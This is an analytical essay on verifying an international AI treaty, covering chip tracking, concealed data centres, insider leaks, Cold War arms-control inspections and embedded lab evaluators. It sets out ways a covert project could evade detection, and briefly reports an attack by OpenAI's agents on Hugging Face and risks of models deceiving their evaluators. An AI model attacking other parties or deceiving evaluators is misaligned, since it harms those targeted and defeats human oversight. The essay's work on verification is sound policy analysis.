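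New chips should be easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If inspectors can account for every new chip, a secret project would have to rely on chips hidden before the treaty began. Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. That range assumes the US carries out the plan competently.

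Those chips need a building, and large buildings are easy to find by satellite. The most useful sign is cooling equipment, which usually stands on the roof or around the walls. Power supplies can be visible too. TechSpot describes how Epoch's researchers followed the construction of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, including gas turbines the company had installed across the state border in Mississippi. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used free satellite images to detect when construction began at 19 sites, but he already knew their locations.

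A fairer test of a search is whether a program can recognise a data centre among other buildings. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier for this in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four that used less. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but there is a physical reason to expect trouble at about that size:

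- A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside such a small building.
- With 1,000, it can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets.
- With 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like the ones on many ordinary shops.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could investigate that many one at a time, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as 100 H100s.

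A project of 2,000 chips would therefore be hard to detect, and developers have trained a leading model on about that many. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the full training at 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for a comparable model, though it notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

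The largest models now take far more computing than DeepSeek-V3, which dates from 2024. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 2,048 chips would take nearly four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 would take about nine and a half months. A state that wanted to match today's frontier models quickly would have to build a site that satellites can normally see, or split the work between several smaller ones.

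### Disguises and false alarms

Clymer's classifier looked for data centres that nobody had tried to hide. A state could put its chips underground, or inside an aluminium smelter, which may use hundreds of megawatts day and night, so another ten would be hard to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they conclude that inspectors can't rule out a site of that size, or one with 10,000, if a state actively conceals it.

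The seabed is a less promising hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training run on 100,000 H100s in sealed capsules under the sea. Cooling would be easy, and a cable could supply the 150–200 megawatts needed. Once the site was running, satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow, calm water.

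Repairs would be the main problem for an undersea data centre. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Staff on land can clean an optical fibre or replug a faulty connector, but nobody could do so inside a sealed capsule, so the data centre would need many spare parts and connections installed in advance. Building it would also require shipyards that can make pressure vessels and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable. Those ships normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely.

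AI makes it practical to search for disguised sites, but it also wrongly flags many ordinary buildings. In an invented example, a country has 200,000 large industrial buildings, one of which hides a data centre. A program that searches satellite images and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would list about 2,000 of them. If a second program checks the electricity records of those buildings and wrongly flags 2%, about 40 remain, which inspectors could visit within a few weeks. But if the first program has a 90% chance of catching the hidden site and the second has a 60% chance, there is only a 54% chance that both catch it and the site stays on the list.

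Old images would make the list less reliable. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) warns that aerial pictures can be out of date and may not show new buildings. The visits would also depend on the host state. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. An AI treaty that depended on visiting 40 factories would need governments to be much more willing to request inspections.

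### A known lab cheating at a declared site

An established lab already has the large cluster, experienced staff and very capable model that a covert project would find hardest to get, so it has no need to buy chips, build anything or recruit. Satellites would not help expose a secret project there, since everyone knows where the lab is and expects it to use a lot of electricity.

To find a secret project, inspectors would have to look for inconsistencies in a lab's records. For example, the payroll might list thirty engineers who log in every day but have contributed nothing to any declared project. Each record might look innocent on its own, but an AI inspector could compare the payroll with the code, the building's entry logs and the chips' work schedules. The lab would have to falsify all these records consistently for as long as the project ran.

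AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes combining digital checks like this with inspectors who work beside the lab's staff and can question them. It compares starting an unapproved training run under these conditions to trying to take off without an air-traffic controller noticing. On-site inspection has a precedent, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

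The comparison with a plane is fair for a large training run, which would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but it is much too optimistic for research. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip data centre, 4% of one month's chip-hours were enough for about 400 experiments at the scale where new methods are often found. Engineers could label these as tests of permitted software.

The lab could also do the forbidden work elsewhere, by renting chips through another company. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch told readers of its data-centre map that even a perfect analysis of a site might not reveal who uses it or how much. Bank records could help, and Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and suspicious hiring. He also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as a covert project to see which chip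 owners will rent to them. A few well-publicised stings might make owners wary of customers who won't explain their work.

Of the three violators, a lab acting on its own seems the easiest to catch in a large violation. It also has the most to lose, since a company with customers and shareholders can't easily survive a conviction. Its government could remove the fear of conviction by secretly ordering the work, but the lab would then be part of a state programme and have the state's help in faking the records.

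### A small group with a few chips

The earlier finding that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett, a colleague of Scher's at MIRI, listed 36 methods that the two models' developers used in the main stage of training. For each method, he estimated how much computing the experiments took in the paper that introduced it.

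One of the 36 methods was the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. The researchers who introduced it in 2017 used a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. At the high end, ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A quarter of the methods needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

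Barnett counted only published experiments, so the figures leave out failures and later tests that confirmed a method worked in larger models. He also couldn't include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the published experiments also used more computing power than a covert group would need, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. A covert group would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner.

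The amount of hardware that researchers use has also been growing, by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, a typical new method in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. A group working in a garage couldn't run that many, but a site of that size would still be far too small for Clymer's classifier to find.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban them outright at 10²⁴. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule within a month using chips it legally owned, but couldn't train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

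Small groups are also likely to struggle to tell which of their ideas are good. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important methods bring different benefits in large and small training runs. A group with 16 chips might have twenty promising ideas and no way to identify the three that would improve a frontier model. We can't tell from Barnett's list how common this problem is, because it contains only methods that large developers had already tested and adopted.

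Some people think a small group might not need to work at scale. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one person argued that researchers would probably find a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale. Neither offered much evidence, but if the first commenter is right, searching for data centres would not be enough to find a secret project.

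Scher points out that ideologically motivated researchers might reveal a secret project by publishing their results or organising events, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors scientific literature for signs of nuclear work. An AI system could read every new machine-learning paper and forum post for signs of secret AI work, but it would miss researchers who keep quiet.

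A state could combine the advantages of small and large projects. It could have 50 teams, each with a few chips and no knowledge of the others, and run their best ideas on a hidden cluster for a few weeks at a time. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding all the teams, so they would need to find the cluster.

### How far a hidden project could get

A project that stays hidden may still achieve little. Larsen gives the AI Futures Project's best guess that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% chance that the true slowdown is between 3.5 and 8 times. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI software is currently improving.

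If the same rule holds for larger gaps, a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would be about 26 times slower than one with all of it (10 times slower at one end of that range and 44 at the other). An intelligence explosion that would take one year with all the world's computing power would then take about 26 years. This fits Plan A's claim that a hidden project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

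But no company has all of the world's computing power. If a company with a tenth of it could bring about an intelligence explosion in a year, a covert project with 1.5% would have only about seven times less computing power than that company and would need a little over four years. Judging the claim therefore requires knowing how long the explosion would take and on how many chips.

Several other assumptions matter as much. If spies stole a leading model, the covert project would start from the frontier instead of having to catch up. The scenario assumes that by January 2030 the countries in the deal are confident in their protections against theft. Larsen says they could stay paused if they weren't, but that the plan relies on them eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. He also wants better estimates of how much a project could learn by training its model on the answers of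 a more capable one. He says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Plan A's openness also helps cheaters. Staff on a covert project could build on the published research with secret work of their own, including work the treaty forbids. Sharing the research only among Chinese and American officials has a similar weakness. As a participant in the same online discussion pointed out, both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method, and each could use it without telling the other.

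The project's members expect detection to improve enough by 2040 for them to be very confident that no covert project existed, partly because of lie detectors. The research described earlier gives little support for relying on lie detectors, though lie detection could improve over fourteen years, and the members also count on better ways to monitor chips.

Even a covert project that would probably fail could be worth trying. In the earlier example, an undetected head start was worth 10, keeping the deal was worth 3 and getting caught was worth 1. If a project has a 10% chance of winning and inspectors catch it otherwise, it is worth 1.9 on average, less than keeping the deal. But a project that doesn't win might still slow the rival down, for instance by finding ways to sabotage its systems, or leave the state better prepared if the deal collapsed. If that outcome is worth 4 and has a 50%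 chance, with the chance of winning still 10% and the chance of getting caught now 40%, the average rises to 3.4, more than keeping the deal.

A secret project would also become easier to hide over time. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The hardware would shrink from a site that satellites can find to one that fits in a shipping container or two, and better chips would shrink it further. A ban on research should slow this down, so the search for data centres depends partly on how well inspectors enforce the ban.

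Astral Codex Ten accepts that a deal like Plan A can't last indefinitely. Once people can train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university might own, any country could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and neither side could check. The plan aims to finish solving AI safety before then.

### The people who would know

When a project is too small to see from space, inspectors depend on someone exposing it. The chance of that rises quickly with the number of insiders. If each of *n* insiders independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

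| Insiders | Chance of exposure in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 22% | 71% |
| 10 | 5% | 22% |

The 0.5% figure is invented, and it covers accidents such as a careless phone call as well as deliberate leaks to the inspectors. The table still shows that smaller projects are easier to hide. A project with 500 insiders would very likely be exposed within a year, while one with 10 would probably stay secret for five.

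The risk that staff will leak a secret AI project depends mainly on how many of them understand what they are working on. A state can keep that number down by giving most staff a false explanation of their work, but anyone who sees through it becomes an insider whom nobody has vetted.

Automation would shrink the number of people needed much further. If AI systems write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, a project that once needed 500 people might need 50, and later 10. These would probably be the people the state trusted most, so each would also be less likely to talk. Scher adds that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on ordinary computers.

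A state that replaced 450 engineers with thousands of copies of a large AI model would have fewer people to keep quiet, but it would have to hide the extra chips needed to run the copies. This matters least for a project that already has a big cluster, since it can run the copies on the same chips between experiments.

Insiders probably don't decide independently whether to report a secret project. They work under the same security service, read the same news and hear what happened to the last person who talked. If the service is very good, hardly anyone will get a message out. If a respected colleague defects safely, several others may follow within a month.

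For example, if there is a 50% chance that security is perfect and a 50% chance that each insider has a 1% chance of exposing the project within a year, the average chance per insider is still 0.5%. But the chance that someone exposes a project with 500 insiders within a year falls from 92% to about 50%, and waiting longer hardly raises it. For 50 insiders, it falls from 22% to 20%.

Silence is much less reassuring if all the insiders might be under perfect security. If a government sees a 20% chance that a rival has a secret project with 500 insiders, and hears nothing for a year, it should lower its estimate to about 2% if the insiders act independently, but only to about 11% if perfect security might be keeping them all quiet.

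Inspectors may be able to make each person on a covert project more likely to talk, though they can't control how many people it employs. If offering protection and asylum raised each insider's yearly chance of talking from 0.5% to 2%, the chance of exposing a project with 50 insiders within a year would rise from 22% to 64%. With 10 insiders, the chance would be only 18% even at the higher rate, and those 10 would be the people least tempted by the offer.

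## Whether passing inspections leads rivals to trust each other

If searches keep finding no covert project and declared sites keep passing checks, each side should grow more confident that the other is keeping the treaty. It's less clear that the two sides should also come to trust each other. Shih and colleagues claim only that verification can give countries more confidence that others are upholding their commitments. Amodo's engineers go further and call nuclear verification trust-building.

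Good inspections can make it harder to learn whether a rival deserves trust. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival B would keep the rule even if nobody could check, and a 70% chance that B would cheat whenever cheating pays. If inspections are strict enough to deter cheating, B complies either way, so after five years without a violation A's estimate is still 30%.

Now suppose inspections catch only 40% of violations in a year. An opportunist who cheats every year would have about an 8% chance of getting through five years undetected, so a clean record should make A about 85% confident that B is faithful. A has learned much more about B's character, but must accept a 15% chance that B cheated the whole time.

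This example assumes that B never changes. Real inspections bring people from both countries together for years, which might change how they, and perhaps their governments, see each other.

### At the factory gate

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both countries had destroyed all of theirs by 1991. To check that neither side was making more, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant at Magna, Utah.

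The Votkinsk factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled it, so inspectors had to tell the two apart. According to the official US history, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) hosts online, they could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. They could also take an image of the missile inside its canister to find its length and diameter. The treaty let them patrol the perimeter and watch the exits, but gave them no general right to explore the factory.

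The imaging machine, an X-ray system called CargoScan, caused the worst dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans stored its magnetic tapes. On 1 March they refused to let the inspectors scan a railcar carrying a missile. The two sides agreed to leave it in a building inside the American compound while their governments talked, but on 9 March the Soviets took it away unscanned. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

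Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the administration feared critics would use the dispute to attack the new arms treaties it hoped to sign that year. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk for five days, and they changed some procedures to meet the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. The Soviets then agreed to let it start operating, and by the end of March the Americans were using it to scan railcars, according to FAS's history.

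The inspectors could never be certain, even when CargoScan worked. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty for the Reagan administration, told the Senate in 1988 that it gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets couldn't deploy a militarily useful force unnoticed. For the missiles the treaty covered, the inspections seem to have met that standard.

The inspections also produced some trust between the people involved. About 30 Americans lived on roughly one hectare at Votkinsk. They had to ask for permission to leave 24 hours ahead, often didn't get it, and always had an escort when they went out. Even so, The Moscow Times (2012) describes lasting friendships between inspectors and hosts, and a few marriages. George Connell, one of the first American commanders there, still spoke with great respect of the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with.

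It is much harder to show that this changed how the governments saw each other. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, write that most experts think relations between the two countries improved first and made the treaty possible. They also argue that cooperative inspections can help create trust, and both could be true. But if goodwill came first, we can't infer from the treaty's success whether inspections would produce goodwill between rivals who start with none.

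### After the inspectors left

INF inspections ended in May 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. After that, each side could check compliance only with its own satellites and other intelligence. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009, but to check long-range missiles under a different treaty, START.

This is close to a test of trust in the strict sense, since each side now had to rely more on the other's word. In 2013 the United States told Russia that it suspected a violation. It later said that Russia had tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometres and then deployed the same missile on mobile launchers. The treaty allowed the long-range test if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but it banned deploying that missile on land. Russia denied that the missile in the long-range tests was the 9M729.

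The evidence might have been convincing, but Washington never showed it to Moscow or the public, and didn't name the missile until late 2017. The treaty's commission first met formally about the dispute in late 2016. Russia had complaints too, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (December 2018) reported that Moscow had refused an inspection of the 9M729. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

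Longer inspections at Votkinsk probably wouldn't have saved the INF Treaty. The inspectors there looked for the missiles of the 1980s, and Podvig and Woolf point out that the treaty had no procedures for determining a new missile's range. An AI treaty could have the same problem much sooner, for example if inspectors could recognise today's training methods but not their replacements.

Two other disputes suggest that a state's response to a violation depends less on the violation's military importance than on the state of relations. In the early 1980s the United States found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. The radar did little for Soviet defences, but Washington pressed the complaint for about six years, until Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it. In 2007 Russia tested a "new" missile that was an existing one with more warheads.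 This could have let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads, but Podvig and Woolf explain that Washington chose not to object. The two sides agreed to tell the missiles apart by a red box on the end of the new one's canister.

### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The year after it signed, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons. At its height, the whole Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

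In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government accused them of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and for years no outsider could investigate at the site.

The first senior scientist to expose the Soviet programme from inside, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, about 16 years after it began to expand. In the earlier example, a project with 500 independent insiders had a 92% chance of exposure within a year. The Soviet programme had far more staff, though many didn't know its purpose, and its security kept nearly all of the others quiet. This is a serious reason to doubt that a large covert AI project would leak quickly.

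After Pasechnik's defection, American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They left more certain that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, while their hosts continued to deny it. The visits gave them a more accurate view of Soviet compliance and reduced whatever trust they had left.

Soviet officials visited American sites that December. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, had believed the United States was secretly making germ weapons too. He later said the trip convinced him it had stopped. The visits might have begun to build trust if more of his colleagues had reacted as he did. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed, and Russia agreed to further visits with the United States and Britain. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military biological sites.

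The convention still has no standing system of verification. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, blames disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls, and cites work by Vaynman and Volpe on why the technology made these disputes harder. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets, so it is far harder to inspect than a missile canister. Small-scale AI research has much the same problem.

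### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The inspectors had stronger rights than almost any before them, including surprise visits, aerial photography and interviews. They dismantled the nuclear programme and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. In 1995 they got Iraq to admit, after four years of denials, that it had made biological weapons.

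In the late 1990s American intelligence also used the access that inspections provided to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Those services protected him personally, but they also helped to hide weapons material, so some of the eavesdropping had a legitimate purpose. American newspapers revealed it in January 1999, after the inspectors had left and the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq. Iraq refused to let that inspection body return.

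The inspections increased confidence about Iraq's weapons but destroyed trust in the inspectors. They also gave other governments a lasting reason to suspect foreign experts who ask for access. If Chinese officials let American inspectors into a data centre, the officials will want to know who else receives the readings.

New inspectors went into Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the invasion the following March. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy, but no active programme to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Hans Blix, who led the search for biological and chemical weapons, asked for more months to finish the work.

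Iraq could not prove that it had complied. It had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without telling inspectors, and its records were too poor to account for them. Its earlier lies made the gaps look deliberate. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators searched the country and concluded that there had been no stockpiles.

A hypothetical example can show why a clean result satisfied some governments and not others. Suppose they all agreed that inspectors had an 80% chance of finding a hidden programme if Iraq had one. A government that thought a programme was 50% likely should lower that to about 17% when inspectors found nothing. A government that started at 95% should lower it only to about 79%. If this government also thought Iraq hid things so well that inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding a programme, it should still be about 94% sure there was one.

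An AI lab can avoid part of Iraq's mistake by keeping good records from the start. Fingerprints of its models and code, handed over as it works, would be much more convincing than an explanation years later. They wouldn't help the lab prove that it has no covert project, since there would be nothing to fingerprint.

### Evaluators inside the labs

AI companies have begun a small experiment with resident inspectors. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

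Later that month, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the one-page text doesn't explain how these reviews should work. A company could arguably keep its promise of an independent assessment by having an auditor visit for a week.

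Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone further than that, on different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | Four assessors at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff, with company computers and office space | Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What OpenAI considers necessary for each assessment, which can include unreleased models, source code and training data |
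| Talking to employees | Employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague | Limited, and at least Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information | OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the whole text |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank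 examiners work for the state and banks can't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

The scheme at OpenAI looks much weaker than the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will do two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest training run of a certain type, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

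Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and thinks it may well satisfy the accord, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

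The approved list matters because an employee with something to report has to go through the employer. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, colleagues may keep quiet if they believe the two men.

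### What a rival learns

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. The report includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

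Anthropic may have been right to do this, but OpenAI and DeepSeek get METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. METR can say that Anthropic made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That gives some confidence to a rival who trusts METR but very little to one who doesn't, and Chinese officials have no obvious reason to trust an American non-profit that works at the invitation of American companies. The assessment also doesn't show that Anthropic kept to a limit on its research, since it hasn't agreed to one.

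An evaluator that depends on continued access may also soften what it writes. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, they got a more complete set of records only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but told readers that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters.

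Financial ties create a similar problem. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

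### Chinese rules on access

In China, state regulators have this kind of access and may inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. Binding rules also cover how companies handle and label that data, and some companies must pass a security assessment before launch. Zhao told The Indian Express that simply publishing a model for others to download may not clearly count as a public service.

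The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is newer, goes further. It lists risks such as models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to stay in the lab during training.

Neither country currently learns much from the other's inspection system. An American evaluator can publish conclusions, but the company still controls some of the evidence and no law requires it to grant access. A Chinese regulator can demand evidence but has no duty to show it to Americans, so Washington would have to trust a regulator that answers to the government whose compliance is in question.

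### From companies to countries

Panda and McKeon warn that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's civilian nuclear industry is really civilian. Under arms control treaties, governments check each other. Embedded evaluators look more like the first kind, except that no international agency is involved. In the American and Soviet treaties, each government analysed the evidence itself and decided whether the other had complied, so the Chinese government would be unlikely to settle for a report from METR.

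Company-level access could still provide a start. Suppose both countries required labs to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. METR at Anthropic and a Chinese institute at DeepSeek could each report every month whether the lab had started an undeclared run above that size. The governments could exchange these reports through their new channel for AI incidents. Each government would suspect the other country's institute of covering for the lab, so the reports would be weak evidence at first.

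Next, each side might send two or three people to watch how the other's evaluators work, without seeing any code. Later they could choose records and check them using a sealed machine. Treating both sides equally would matter throughout. According to FAS, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors in Utah.

OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent in August 2025, when they published tests of each other's public models after relaxing some safeguards that would have interfered with the testing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each company found faults in the other's models, and that Anthropic judged two OpenAI models to be at least as well aligned as its own. The exchange showed that rivals can share unwelcome findings without a scandal, but testing a public model reveals far less than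 opening a lab to inspectors would.

A way to settle disputes may be the most useful thing to build early. Problems at Votkinsk went from the site to the two governments and then to a commission in Geneva. FAS's history describes how experience at the gate led to clearer rules in 1989. A US-China AI commission could practise on minor matters, such as a missing log or a broken meter, before it had to deal with an accusation that might end the treaty.

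### Competition law and trade secrets

Labs couldn't set all this up by themselves, because competition law limits what rivals may agree to do. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two labs that used the same evaluator to check their safeguards would probably have little legal trouble. If they agreed to delay their next models, or told each other when to expect them, regulators could see that as collusion. China's Anti-Monopoly Law is more explicit and generally prohibits agreements between competitors to restrict the development of new technology.

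A treaty that both countries wrote into law would avoid much of this antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying their governments rather than making a private deal. For trials before the treaty, American labs could ask the Justice Department whether it planned to object, or Congress could pass an exemption. Evaluators could also reduce the risk by reporting only whether a lab had kept a rule, and by telling the government before any competitor. A yes-or-no answer is safer than a detailed report because it reveals less about a lab's plans to its rivals, which is the concern under the Sherman Act.

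Trade secrets need separate protection. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a lab would want every inspector to be legally bound to confidentiality. American law also makes it a crime to take trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government, and export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. A treaty would need exceptions to these rules for authorised inspections, and similar exceptions to China's laws on data and state secrets.

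Employees would need an exception too. Federal law protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an American official in order to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't mention foreign or international inspectors. A researcher at OpenAI who showed a treaty inspector evidence of restricted research could therefore face a lawsuit, even if the treaty encouraged the disclosure.

Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has managed a milder version of the risk that inspectors will leak secrets. Its inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants under rules on what they may record and whom they may tell. A leaked chemical process can cost a company a lot of money, but leaked code from a frontier lab could also help a rival state catch up.

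The labs are already worried about leaks between American companies. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the bar covered whole organisations, it would rule out METR, which now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and could compare them. If it covered only individuals, METR could keep separate teams and share only their conclusions.

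An evaluator that knew the secrets of several labs would also attract thieves. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Intelligence services would probably try much harder to break into a treaty body that held the secrets of every leading lab in both countries.
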